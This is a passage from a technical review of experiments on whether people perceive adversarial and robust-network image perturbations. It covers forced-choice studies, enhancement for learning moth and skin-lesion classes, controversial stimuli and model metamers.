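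Unlike the pictures above, Dujmović and colleagues' were made by following a gradient, starting from random pixels and taking steps until AlexNet or ResNet-18, two standard networks, gave a class more than 99% confidence. On each trial, participants saw three of these pictures beside five real photographs of a class and picked the picture that contained an object of that class. The 200 participants performed at chance overall, and did not do reliably better on any single picture. Participants had done better than chance with Zhou and Firestone's static-like pictures, but those came from an evolutionary search, and on close inspection many have a small object near the middle. People's judgments therefore depend on the search method as well as the network.

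Dujmović and colleagues also tested whether people agree with labels that networks agree on. From 10,000 evolved pictures, they selected 20 that at least nine of ten networks confidently put in the same class. When the other labels offered were tempting, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on more than 90% of these pictures, while a random person and a random network agreed on about 10%.

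Removing pictures that really did look like the class lowered that last figure, as did basing the tempting labels on names that 20 other viewers had suggested for the pictures. The researchers also selected pictures that happened to fool many networks, which differs from optimising pictures against many networks from the start. The result therefore does not rule out a benefit from ensembles, but it is a clear reason not to use agreement among standard networks as a substitute for asking people.

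### Which of two pictures looks more like a cat?

When people are asked to label a photograph, their answers mostly depend on the object it shows. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people two altered copies of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asking which looked more like a given class. Both copies show the same cat or omelette, so the object itself gives people no reason to prefer either.

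They averaged the logits of six standard ImageNet networks and turned the result into the log-odds of a broad class such as "cat" against everything else. To make the pictures, they raised or lowered that score within ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels. At 256 by 256 pixels, the smallest budget allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 3.5, close to the budget of 3 that Ilyas and colleagues used when they relabelled ImageNet pictures. The largest allows a change of up to about 28, close to the main budget of Gaziv and colleagues.

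The three main experiments each used a different kind of second copy. Each online participant judged 96 pairs, plus eight easy ones to check that they were paying attention.

| Photograph shows | One copy | Other copy | Participants | Average choice of the copy the networks favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The class asked about | Score for that class raised | Score for that class lowered | 389 | 53–55% |
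| Something else | Score for the class asked about raised | Same change, mirrored left to right | 396 | 55–57% |
| Something else | Score for the class asked about raised | Score for another absent class raised | 389 | 55–57% |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over the four budgets.) The preference appeared for every class tested and grew with the budget. It was reliable in all three experiments even at the smallest budget. At that budget, when the two copies were altered toward different classes, people chose as the networks predicted on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the pictures did so on 85.3%.

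The first of these designs comes closest to testing whether a higher dog score makes a dog look more doglike. People compared two versions of a dog photograph, one with the score raised and one with it lowered, and slightly preferred the raised one. But they might have preferred it because lowering the score had damaged the other version. Since neither version was the original photograph, the experiment doesn't establish that raising the score improved on the original. Veerabadran and colleagues also point out that raising a score might just sharpen a picture and lowering it might blur it. Sharpening would make a dog easier to recognise, but it would do the same for a cat or a bottle.

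The mirrored change controls for the amount and kind of noise, but people may still notice one change more than the other. In a separate test, the copies with the raised score did look more distorted, but the distortion did not explain people's choices.

In the third design, the researchers kept the pictures the same and changed the question. A pair might be two copies of a picture of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People were asked to choose the more catlike copy in some blocks and the more trucklike copy in others. Their answers shifted with the question, which a general preference for sharp, clean or noisy pictures can't explain. The design's weakness is that it isn't obvious what someone means by calling one omelette more catlike than another. Still, this is the most convincing evidence that people can respond to something specific to a class in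 changes made with standard networks.

People may respond partly to edges in the altered images. Veerabadran and colleagues compared pictures altered using convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small local filters, and self-attention networks, which can relate any part of a picture to any other. When 396 people were asked which of two pictures looked more like the target class, they tended to choose the one from the self-attention networks. Those networks' changes followed edges in the photograph more closely, and this difference correlated weakly with people's choices (0.16).

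The way the researchers altered the images may have helped people see something in them. At each step, they rotated, shifted or rescaled the picture at random so that the changes would survive different screens and viewing angles. These transformations also act as an image prior. The transformations and the use of six networks make this a more favorable test than plain ascent on one standard network, for which Gaziv and colleagues' later comparison found no effect on viewers.

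### A preference too weak to change a name

People made few errors when they had to say what a single altered picture showed, even at the largest budget of 16, although the same changes biased their choices between two pictures. A simple model of choice explains both results.

Suppose that each look at a picture gives a viewer an impression of how catlike it is, equal to a fixed value plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The photograph contributes $c$ to both copies, and the changes add $a$ to one and $b$ to the other. A viewer who picks the stronger impression picks the first copy with probability

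$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(c+a)-(c+b)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The photograph's own contribution cancels, however uncatlike it is. A choice rate of 52% corresponds to a difference of only $0.07\sigma$, and 56% to about $0.21\sigma$.

When people name a picture, the photograph's contribution does not cancel. Suppose a viewer calls a picture "cat" only when the impression passes some threshold, and a picture of an omelette falls $4\sigma$ below that threshold. The viewer will call the omelette a cat about 3 times in 100,000. Adding $0.07\sigma$ raises that to 4 times in 100,000, and adding $0.21\sigma$ raises it to 8. No practical naming experiment could detect either increase.

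The forced choice detects it by adding up many weak preferences. If the 96 pairs were divided evenly over the four budgets, each participant judged 24 pairs at the smallest budget. Someone with a preference of 52% would choose as the networks predict about 12.5 times instead of 12, but luck typically moves that count by more than two, so one person's answers can't reveal the preference. With 389 people there are about 9,300 answers, and luck typically moves the average by only about half a percentage point, so an excess of two points over 50% is easy to detect.

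An average of 52% could also arise if 4% of the pairs had an obvious answer and people guessed on the rest. Veerabadran and colleagues checked how preferences varied across pictures in the third design and found no sign that a few unusual pictures produced the effect. Inattention explains little of the gap between people and networks. If people had guessed on a tenth of the trials, a measured 52% would mean a preference of 52.2% on the others.

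A result above chance therefore shows that these changes aren't pure noise to people. When the question is switched between two classes, it also shows that people respond partly to something specific to the class. It doesn't show that people would give the picture the network's label, or that they rely on the same patterns as the network. For example, faint whisker-like marks could account for the whole human preference while grain accounts for nearly all of the rise in score. The excess over 50% also doesn't measure how much of the change people can see, because it depends on how variable their impressions are. In the model above, halving the noise in those impressions would raise 52% to 54% with the same pictures.

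Letting people decline to answer changes what a test can detect. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes an interface with ten class labels and a "Cannot tell" button, which separates recognition from lucky guesses when an alteration has destroyed most of the information in a picture. This design works well for testing whether people recognise a class. If viewers had a preference of only $0.07\sigma$, however, most would probably press the button nearly every time, and the test would miss the preference.

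Zhou and Firestone draw a related distinction between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but an ordinary classifier has only one score for both. They think their participants mostly saw resemblances, and that few would have come up with the network's labels unprompted. Resemblance is still enough for a gain that is meaningful to people, since a dog photograph that looks a little more doglike has improved even if everyone already called it a dog. These studies leave the size of the improvement uncertain.

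In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies that showed altered pictures to people, including Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, and found that they typically left out at least one basic safeguard, such as calculating in advance how many participants they needed, reporting effect sizes or checking attention. Veerabadran and colleagues did report effect sizes and check attention, but they set their sample sizes by comparison with earlier studies. In Fazlija and colleagues' own experiment, 346 participants rated whether pictures looked modified, and people noticed the changes from all six attacks tested. Those attacks altered colours or used diffusion models, without a limit on pixel changes. The ratings show whether people noticed a change, but not whether the pictures looked more like another class to them.

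*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used networks fitted to brain scans to predict the responses of brain regions that specialise in faces, bodies or scenes. It then altered pictures, mostly too faintly for people to notice, to change those predicted responses. The changes followed brain-like directions in the robust networks but not in the standard ones. The responses were only predicted, so they don't show that viewers would have seen more of a face.

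## People judging and learning from images altered by robust networks

Images altered using robust networks change people's answers so strongly that an experimenter can simply ask what a picture shows. Gaziv and colleagues altered the same photographs with one standard network and three robust ones, and asked people to name the animal in each. Talbot and colleagues later used robust networks to make animals easier to recognise and to teach people unfamiliar classes, such as moth species.

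### Naming an animal after a fifth of a second

The four networks in the 2023 experiment were ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, with training budgets of 1, 3 and 10 for the three robust ones. Each photograph showed one of nine classes: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, monkeys, fish, crabs or insects. The researchers used each network to make nine altered versions of a photograph. One version moved the network's answer away from the correct class without targeting another, and the other eight each targeted a different wrong class.

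The researchers recruited 119 participants online. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine labelled buttons, with no time limit. They got feedback only on unaltered pictures, so they couldn't learn which answers the researchers expected for the altered ones.

People sometimes press a button without having looked. To correct for this, the researchers mixed in pictures of a plain circle or triangle, which an attentive person should never get wrong. Each participant's mistakes on these gave an estimate of $\gamma$, the share of trials on which that person guesses. If guesses fall evenly on the nine buttons, a measured rate $\hat p$ corresponds to an attentive rate of

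$$p=\frac{\hat p-\gamma/9}{1-\gamma}$$

The supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023), reports an average $\gamma$ of 4.9% and a median of zero. At that average, the correction raises a measured 57.6% to 60%, so it makes little difference to the results.

People named the wrong animal 11.6% of the time on unaltered photographs and 13.4% of the time when random noise was added within an ℓ2 budget of 30, a difference within the margin of error. When the robust network trained at a budget of 3 was used to alter the photographs within the same budget of 30, people named a different animal from the original about 90% of the time. Changes made using the standard network had a very weak effect.

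Damage to the picture alone could cause such errors, so the versions aimed at a particular class are more informative. At a budget of 30, people chose the class that the robust network had aimed at about 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 11%, but people seldom need to guess when they can recognize what is in a picture, so their error rate on unaltered pictures is a better baseline. That rate was 11.6%, an average of about 1.5% for each of the eight wrong answers. The altered pictures therefore raised the rate of a given wrong answer, such as "cat" for a dog, from roughly 1.5% to 60%.

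As a control, the researchers blended each starting photograph with a random photograph of the target class, as far as the budget allowed. A budget of 30 covers about 23% of the typical distance between two photographs and leaves a faint image of a cat over the dog. Blending had no effect on people's answers at any budget up to 30. Changes guided by a robust network therefore did far more to make people see a cat than blending in a real cat photograph with the same budget.

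Images altered using the standard network didn't move people's answers towards the target class either. This is compatible with the slight preferences that Veerabadran and colleagues found when people compared pairs of pictures, because a naming test would miss effects that weak.

With the network trained at a budget of 3, people chose the target class in more than 10% of answers once the ascent budget reached about 9. The network trained at 10 needed about 11, and the one trained at 1 was much less effective. An intermediate level of robustness seems to work best on people, much as Srinivas and colleagues found with their automatic measure of how natural gradients look. Training at a budget of 3 guarantees nothing about changes ten times as large, so it was not obvious that ascent at a budget of 30 would produce changes people could see.

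### People compared with a second robust network

Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a twin of each guide network, which had the same design and training but different random starting weights. The guide network itself would be a poor comparison, because ascent uses its gradient directly and can't do the same with a person's visual system. Very small changes guided by the standard network misled its twin but left people almost unaffected. When the guide was the network trained at 3, people and the twin responded similarly, but changes typically had to be about twice as large to make people miss the original class as often as the twin did.

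Suppose the twin stops assigning the original class to half of the pictures at a budget of 10, and people stop at 20. At a budget of 10, the change then affects the network more than it affects most viewers. Part of the change may be invisible to people, even though it came from a robust network. Or people may see all of it but need stronger evidence than the network does before they stop calling the animal a dog. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because viewers report only the class that seems most likely to them.

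Brief viewing alone didn't cause these errors. At a budget of 20, people failed to recognize the original class about as often when they saw the picture for 800 milliseconds as when they saw it for 100, and at most modestly more often when they saw it for 17. Elsayed and colleagues, by contrast, had relied on showing images briefly.

### Other starting pictures and other targets

The first results came from ImageNet photographs, the kind of picture the networks had trained on. Gaziv and colleagues repeated the targeted test at a budget of 30, starting from three other kinds of picture.

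| Starting picture | How often people chose the target class |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 60% |
| Pictures of the same nine classes from other sources | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

Chance is about 11% in each case. The drop for unfamiliar photographs is small, so the effect doesn't depend on quirks of one collection. Images started from noise got the highest rate, but they are the weakest evidence that people saw the target animal, because they contain no other animal to compete with it. A vague resemblance is enough to make the target the best of the nine choices. The researchers say that ascent from noise often failed to produce convincing pictures of some classes.

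The researchers also tried nine new targets, including koalas, octopuses and reindeer, without using a class score. They averaged the network's internal activity over 60 photographs of each animal, then altered a picture so that the network's activity in response to it moved closer to that average. People still tended to choose the intended animal, though less often than in the main experiment. This suggests that the visible changes come from what a robust network represents internally, and not only from the final layer that computes the logits.

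In another test, they altered images towards two classes at once, such as frog and bird, or monkey and crab. With perfect success, people would have chosen each class half the time. The results fell short, but the images often combined recognisable features of both animals rather than just placing them side by side. Aiming at three classes within the same budget was much harder.

All of these networks had the same design, and most of the work used ℓ2 budgets. When the researchers used ℓ∞ budgets for the ascent, they found the pictures similar but slightly less clean. Networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets were significantly less effective for guiding the ascent.

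The main experiment adjusted pictures to lower the training loss for the target class, which depends on every class's logit. When a picture of a dog was changed toward a cat, some of the improvement could therefore have come from removing the dog rather than adding a cat. Removal alone can't explain why people chose the intended class out of the eight that were wrong for the original picture, but the 60% doesn't measure how much each kind of change contributed. The experiment also never started with a picture of the target class, so it doesn't test whether raising the dog score makes a photograph of a dog look more doglike.

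### Making an animal easier to recognise

Talbot and colleagues tested that with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at a budget of 3. They raised the logit of the exact ImageNet class of the animal already in the photograph, such as "grasshopper", while people had to choose among 16 broader names, such as "insect". Each picture appeared for 17 milliseconds between blank screens.

The 62 participants gave 17,856 answers, 288 each. Every participant saw a mixture of nine kinds of picture: unaltered photographs, photographs enhanced at budgets of 5, 10, 15 and 20, photographs processed by three ordinary enhancement methods, and photographs with the correct logit lowered. Each kind received about 1,980 answers, so chance would typically move its accuracy by only about one percentage point. Accuracy rose from 75% to 84% at the largest budget.

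Two of the ordinary methods adjust contrast and lighting, and the third is the automatic setting in Adobe's photo editor Lightroom. They changed the images by average ℓ2 distances of 43, 106 and 26, all larger than the largest ascent budget, but none significantly affected accuracy. This is good evidence that ascent didn't help merely by making pictures crisper or brighter, although none of the three methods was a plain sharpening filter.

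In a further experiment in their appendix, Talbot and colleagues compared six guide networks at a budget of 20. Changes from a standard ResNet-50 had a negligible effect on people's accuracy. A network trained on pictures pasted together from pieces of two photographs is somewhat harder to fool, but its changes didn't help significantly either. Among ResNet-50s adversarially trained at budgets of 1, 3 and 10, the one trained at 3 produced the most helpful changes. A robust vision transformer helped about as much, although the researchers averaged its gradient over ten randomly shifted, resized and recoloured views of the picture, which also acts as an image prior.

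The comparison with the standard network is especially useful because the goal, the budget and the type of network were the same. Ascent can easily raise a standard network's logit, yet people did not noticeably benefit, which suggests that nearly all of the gain came from exploiting the network. However, the test measures only whether people name the images correctly. They might still have slightly preferred the altered images if they had seen them beside the originals.

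Talbot and colleagues also tested whether the choice of score matters. Twenty people saw pictures at a budget of 10, some made by raising the correct logit and some by lowering the training loss. Raising the logit improved people's accuracy more. Lowering the loss helped significantly only for photographs that the network hadn't trained on. The researchers had expected this because a photograph that the network already classifies confidently has little loss left, while its logit can still rise.

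The gains were largest for photographs with a low starting logit, which people also found harder. Average accuracy may have levelled off near a budget of 20 because the easy photographs left little room for improvement, or because raising the logit further added less information that people could use. Either way, the logit can keep rising after people's accuracy has stopped improving, so equal rises in the logit don't always help people equally.

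### Predicting which photographs people get wrong

The same network could also predict people's mistakes on unaltered photographs. Talbot and colleagues took its logit for the correct class on each of 2,400 photographs and fitted a curve that used only this number to predict whether a viewer would answer correctly. They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer goes with a higher logit than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They report an AUC of 0.711 for unmodified photographs alone and 0.72 when they included pictures that had gone through ordinary enhancement or ascent on standard networks.

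That leaves many mistakes unexplained, but it was better than the earlier measures of difficulty the researchers tested, even combined. A robust network's logit was also a much better predictor than a standard network's. In photographs of colon tissue, the logit was higher on average when more of seven expert pathologists agreed on the diagnosis.

A correlation between logits and people's accuracy on natural photographs doesn't guarantee that raising the logit will raise accuracy, a problem known as causal Goodhart. A logit might be low because the animal is small or partly hidden, and gradient ascent could raise it without making the animal easier to see. The enhancement experiment tested this directly, and for the robust network the correlation held under optimisation, at least up to a budget of 20.

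### What ascent changed in the photographs

Some changes strengthened what was already in the image by increasing contrast and exaggerating the animal's features. On average, ascent changed the centre of a photograph more than the edges, which is consistent with it acting mostly on the main subject. Other changes made competing objects less visible. In one photograph of an antelope with buffalo behind it, ascent blurred some of the buffalo and nearly erased others.

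Ascent also added things that weren't in the original photographs. Talbot and colleagues, who call these additions hallucinations, show one image in which something like a whole extra antelope appeared in the foreground. If a viewer answers "antelope" because of the extra animal, the gain is meaningful to people, but the original antelope may be no easier to see. A naming test counts "antelope" as correct whether the image gained an extra antelope, showed the original one more clearly, or only lost its buffalo.

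### Learning unfamiliar classes

In the remaining experiments, people learned classes they didn't already know. The first task used four species of moth from the genus *Idaea*. The second used four kinds of skin lesion: benign moles, melanomas, basal cell carcinomas and benign keratoses. In both tasks, participants sorted the pictures under the names Ajax, Eris, Leda and Tyro, which were assigned at random, so that real names couldn't give hints. The third task used colon tissue, which participants classified as benign or malignant.

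Each participant judged 128 training pictures and learned the correct answer after each one. They then took a test with 40 new, unmodified pictures and no feedback. Pictures stayed on the screen for up to 10 seconds, so learning didn't depend on brief glimpses.

The researchers adapted robust networks to each task and altered the training pictures to raise

$$z_t(x+\delta)-\frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{c\neq t}z_c(x+\delta)$$

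where $C$ is the set of classes in the task. This is the correct logit minus the average of the others, so any term common to all the logits cancels out. The networks couldn't learn such fine distinctions when the attacks in training had a budget of 3, so the researchers used 1. Small differences between moth species may be too easy for a stronger attack to reverse.

The enhancement budget was 8 in the first block of 16 pictures and halved with each new block, and enhancement stopped after the sixth. The researchers also tried choosing easier training pictures without altering them. In this selection, the first block used only the 10% of pictures in each class with the highest logits for the correct class, and that share rose by 15 percentage points per block until it included every picture. The full method, L-WISE, combined enhancement with this selection.

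For the moth and skin tasks, they tested each part separately, and also tested it with the affected pictures in shuffled order.

| Training pictures | Moths: accuracy on unmodified test pictures | Moths: gain in margin above chance | Skin lesions: accuracy on unmodified test pictures | Skin lesions: gain in margin above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, chosen at random | 47% | | 38% | |
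| Enhanced, strongest enhancement first | 58% | 46.8% | 45% | 56.5% |
| Enhanced, shuffled | 53% | 23.0% | 39% | 11.2%, not significant |
| Easy pictures first | 49% | 8.1%, not significant | 44% | 53.2% |
| Easy pictures, shuffled | 58% | 45.2% | 45% | 58.2% |
| Enhanced and easy pictures first (L-WISE) | 60% | 57.6% | 47% | 72.3% |

The study's headline result is that L-WISE improved accuracy by 33% to 72%. These figures are gains in the margin above chance, not in accuracy itself. With four classes, guessing gives 25%, so for moths the margin rose from 22 points to 35:

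$$\frac{0.60-0.25}{0.47-0.25}-1\approx0.59$$

The 57.6% relative gain in the table, calculated from unrounded figures, was a rise of about 13 percentage points. Skin lesions had the largest relative gain, 72.3%, because the control group scored only 13 points above chance, but the rise was smaller, about 9 points. The 33% relative gain was for colon tissue. The accuracies that Talbot and colleagues give for its two classes average about 63.5% without help and 68% with L-WISE, a rise of about 4.5 points, where guessing would give 50%. L-WISE also shortened the training by 20% to 23%, although every participant saw the same number of pictures.

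Enhancement alone raised accuracy by 11 points for moths and 7 for skin lesions. These comparisons had about 30 participants in each enhancement group and about 60 in each control group. In pilot experiments, individual accuracies had a standard deviation of about 10 points. With that much variation, the difference between two group averages would typically vary by about 2 points by chance, so both gains are well beyond what chance would explain.

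Shuffling the order of the enhanced pictures cut the moth gain to 6 points and left almost no gain for skin lesions. Shuffling the easy, unaltered pictures didn't reduce their benefit, and for moths it worked significantly better than showing easy pictures first. The full method had the highest averages, but it was not significantly better than enhancement alone or shuffled easy pictures alone.

Altering pictures to raise their logits thus helped people about as much as choosing real pictures that already had high logits. If the robust network's logits were prone to causal Goodhart, we would expect choosing pictures to help and altering them to fail. The similar results are some evidence against this, although with groups of this size the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two methods.

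### What a gain on untouched pictures adds

An altered picture can lead people to the right label through features that have little to do with the class itself. Suppose ascent had added an artificial stripe to every moth of one species. Participants would have learned to associate the stripe with "Ajax" and answered well during training, but they would have failed the test, where the moths have no stripe. Better results on unaltered pictures suggest that ascent emphasised features that real moths also have, and made them easier for people to notice and remember. In one species, for example, it enlarged a distinctive spot on each wing that naturalists use for identification.

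This experiment is similar to the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, but the learners were people instead of a new network, so whatever helped them must have been visible. But here the labels were correct, and the control group also learned something from the unaltered moths, so only the difference between the groups is evidence about the alterations.

Enhancement might also have helped without teaching people a particular feature. It could have directed their attention to the right part of the image, or made the first trials easy enough to keep them motivated. The second explanation fits the finding that order mattered. But the shuffled moth group had no trend from easy to hard and still did significantly better than the control group. Shuffling produced no such gain for skin lesions, so the evidence that the alterations helped apart from their order comes mainly from the moth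 task.

Participants without full help were more likely to quit. Six of the nine people who withdrew from the moth task were in the control group, as were six of the 13 who withdrew from the skin task. If struggling participants tended to leave, their departure would have raised the control group's average and made the reported gains slightly too small.

None of the learning groups trained on pictures enhanced by a standard network. The recognition experiment gives good reason to expect that such pictures wouldn't have helped, but that comparison could have separated the effect of the robust network from the effects of altering pictures in general. A group trained on pictures enhanced in some ordinary way, most strongly at the start, would have helped test whether an easy start was enough.

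### Enhancement that people could see but not learn from

A pilot experiment on skin lesions started at a budget of 20 instead of 8 and lowered it steadily. Participants' accuracy fell suddenly once the enhancement stopped, and they did not do significantly better than the control group on unmodified pictures. Talbot and colleagues suspect that participants had learned exaggerated features and couldn't find the subtler versions in real lesions. If so, enhancement can help people classify the enhanced pictures while teaching them a poor idea of the class.

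At large budgets, benign moles turned into smooth blobs, which illustrate the problem. In terms of Bayes' rule, the blobs may be very unlikely to show any other lesion without being typical of moles. A learner who trained on them would know one useful difference between moles and melanoma but might mistake an uneven, harmless mole for melanoma.

The smaller budgets in the main experiment may have avoided most of this. With L-WISE, the share of benign moles that people identified correctly rose from 43% to 47%, and the share of melanomas from 37% to 42%. The gains were larger for basal cell carcinomas (41% to 56%) and benign keratoses (30% to 43%). The experiment had too few participants to establish differences between classes, so these figures don't show that the uniform moles held learners back.

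A bias in a network's training data can also show up in the pictures it alters. The skin collection consists mostly of pictures of pale skin, and melanoma tends to look different on darker skin. Raising the melanoma logit might therefore make a picture look more like typical melanoma on pale skin. People would more easily recognise the result as the melanoma they had learned, but doctors who trained on such pictures might become worse at spotting the disease in patients with darker skin. Talbot and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. Selecting pictures with high logits carries the same risk, even though every picture is real.

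Talbot (2026), in *Emulating and Enhancing Human Visual Perception and Learning with Image-Computable Models*, tested the method with first-year pathology residents in a randomised study and found that its benefits for learning and retention depended on the task. In a separate experiment on tissue images, enhancement improved performance on difficult test cases, while the order of the images mainly helped with easy ones, which is further evidence that enhancement does more than give learners an easy start.

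The new work also used a single step of ascent instead of many, which reduced the invented features, probably because one step uses only the gradient at the original picture. With many steps, ascent can add a faint trace of a feature that was never in the tissue, then strengthen it as later gradients respond to the trace.

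## Tests built to make robust networks and primate vision disagree

When researchers use a robust network to change a photograph toward a chosen class, people often name that class when they see the result. The network and people therefore respond to some of the same things in an image, but they could still differ greatly, because the method works whenever people can see enough of the change, whatever else it contains. A stricter test searches for images on which a network and people should give different answers if they differ at all.

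Ordinary photographs are poor at revealing how two classifiers differ. Two classifiers that each get 95% of photographs right must agree on at least 90% of them, even if one relies on an animal's shape and the other on faint grain in the image. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find or make pictures on which they disagree.

### Pictures that two networks classify differently

Nobody can compute the gradient of a viewer's answer, so researchers can't use it to search directly for images that a network and a person classify differently. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, instead searched for images that two networks confidently put in different classes. People's answer to such a *controversial stimulus* can't match both networks' answers, so at least one network's answer must differ from theirs. An adversarial example doesn't guarantee such a difference,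 because altering the image may also change people's answer.

To make an image that network A classifies as a 7 and network B as a 3, Golan and colleagues started from random noise and ran gradient ascent on the score

$$c(x)=\min\big\{p_A(7),\;1-p_A(3),\;p_B(3),\;1-p_B(7)\big\}$$

Each network gave every digit its own probability, so it could detect two digits in one picture, or none. Suppose A gives 7 a probability of 0.95 and 3 a probability of 0.1, while B gives 3 a probability of 0.8 and 7 a probability of 0.3. The score is the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for 7 (0.95), one minus its probability for 3 (0.9), B's probability for 3 (0.8), and one minus its probability for 7 (0.7). The researchers wanted a score of at least 0.75, so the ascent would have to continue, mainly by lowering B's probability for 7.

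They compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits in this way, in 36 pairs. When both networks in a pair were ordinary classifiers, the pictures were usually meaningless to people, although each network assigned high confidence to its digit. One network still classified these pictures as digits even though it had been trained on many pictures without digits. When one network in the pair had been adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget, the pictures showed traces of real digits, which tended to match that network's answer.

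The clearest digits came from pairs that included a generative classifier. One of these, Analysis by Synthesis, has a separate model of what pictures of each digit look like and calculates how likely a picture is under each model. This likelihood is $p(x\mid y)$, which an ordinary classifier doesn't estimate. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of the controversial pictures and 100 ordinary ones, and Analysis by Synthesis predicted their ratings best. On small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, the best predictor was a classifier that combines ordinary and generative training. No network fully explained people's answers in either experiment. Still, the ranking is what one would expect from Bayes' rule, and it is more encouraging than the results for the early generative classifier that Goodfellow and his co-authors easily fooled.

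Controversial stimuli show where networks differ from each other, but they can miss any way in which all the networks differ from people. If two networks have learned the same non-robust feature for "3", strengthening that feature raises the probability of "3" in both, which doesn't help a search for images on which they disagree.

### Four robust classifiers and sixty people

In the earlier work, two robust networks set against each other often produced pictures that people couldn't recognise. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, considered this an indirect test of whether networks and people divide up objects the same way, because classifiers learn to tell classes apart, not to tell objects from meaningless patterns. They wanted disagreements over pictures that people could classify consistently, so they searched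 only among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet.

They gave one classifier $f$ the target class $A$, gave another classifier $g$ the target class $B$, and minimised

$$-\log f\big(A\mid G(u)\big)-\log g\big(B\mid G(u)\big)$$

where $G$ is the generator and $u$ is a list of 130 numbers. Two of these numbers set how much of each target class the generator mixes into the picture, and the other 128 determine everything else about it. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, keeping to the regions of $u$ that did well. It used no gradients, so a network that hides its gradients would gain no protection. A generator usually weakens what an optimised picture can reveal about a classifier, since the generator draws the fur. It does less harm here, where the question is only how two classifiers and some people label the same picture.

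The four classifiers were two convolutional networks, a ResNet-101 and a ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, a ViT-B and a Swin-L. All were trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. The eight classes, which included golden retriever, lion, container ship and race car, gave 56 ordered pairs of targets. Each pair of targets was combined with each of the six pairs of classifiers, and three pictures were made for each combination, 1,008 in all. Sixty people judged 168 pictures each, with no time limit. For each picture, they chose between the two target classes and marked their answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. Every picture got ten judgements, for a total of 10,080.

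| Who is compared with one person's answer | Pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Those made to set it against another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The majority of the nine other viewers | The same | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Those made with two of the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| Seventeen robust classifiers that took no part in the search | All | 67.3% on average |
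| One other person | All | 81.3% on average |

The design fixes the average of the first row at 50%, which is what a coin would score. The two classifiers always give opposite answers and the person has to choose one of those answers, so every judgement matches one classifier and not the other. The four classifiers' scores (51.3, 50.8, 49.3 and 48.6) would therefore average 50% whether the classifiers were very like people or nothing like them. If someone could search for pictures on which two particular people disagree, those two would also match a third person half the time on average.

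Reznik and colleagues also report that agreement stayed near 50% on pictures that all ten viewers classified the same way and on answers that people marked as certain. The same arithmetic applies to both subsets, so neither shows a larger mismatch.

The design does not fix how the matches divide between the classifiers. If one classifier had drawn its boundaries where people do, it would have matched people's answers on nearly all the pictures that set it against another classifier. The researchers simulated viewers who followed one classifier's outputs, with a realistic amount of noise, and that classifier matched them on 85.5% to 87.9% of the pictures aimed at it. With real viewers, the more successful classifier of a pair never matched more than 57.9% of answers, and no split differed significantly from 50:50. None of the four classifiers is therefore close to a full model of how people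 classify these pictures, and none is clearly closer than the rest.

The second row shows that one person's answer was highly predictable from other people's, so the even splits didn't come from people guessing at ambiguous pictures. But viewers may not have seen a convincing lion or race car. They couldn't answer "neither", and someone who sees a brownish shape on grass will choose "lion" over "container ship" without seeing a lion.

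A further analysis considered how strongly a classifier preferred one class and how sure the person was. The average score on this measure isn't fixed in advance, because a classifier may prefer its class only slightly when people choose the other one. On a scale where 0 means no correspondence and 1 is perfect, the ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and the ConvNeXt-L 0.15, both reliably above zero. The two transformers scored lower, and not significantly above zero. The strength of the convolutional networks' preferences therefore corresponded to people's judgements, but only weakly.

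The seventeen uninvolved classifiers provide the best evidence because their agreement with people could have taken any value. It ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, well above chance, but averaged 14 points below the agreement between two people. Both figures compare single viewers, so individual variation alone can't explain the gap. More robust classifiers did not agree with people more, although with only seventeen classifiers the study could have detected only a fairly strong relationship.

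The 14-point gap may still exaggerate how far robust classifiers and people differ in general. Whatever a viewer answers, at least one of the two robust classifiers behind each picture gives a different answer. Other robust classifiers learned from the same photographs and often have similar designs, so they probably share some of those errors, whereas no person took part in the search. Reznik and colleagues left out networks built directly from the four, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

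### Pictures that one network treats as equivalent

Another way to look for disagreement needs only one network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, took a photograph $x$, started from random noise $x'$, and changed the noise by gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert a_\ell(x')-a_\ell(x)\rVert}{\lVert a_\ell(x)\rVert}$$

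where $a_\ell$ is the network's activity at layer $\ell$. If the search succeeds, every later layer responds to the two pictures in nearly the same way, and the network gives both the same class. The result is a *model metamer*, after the term for physically different colours that look identical to people. If the network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should put the metamer in the same class as the photograph. Ilyas and his co-authors used much the same procedure to build training sets, but started from other photographs and didn't ask people to name the results.

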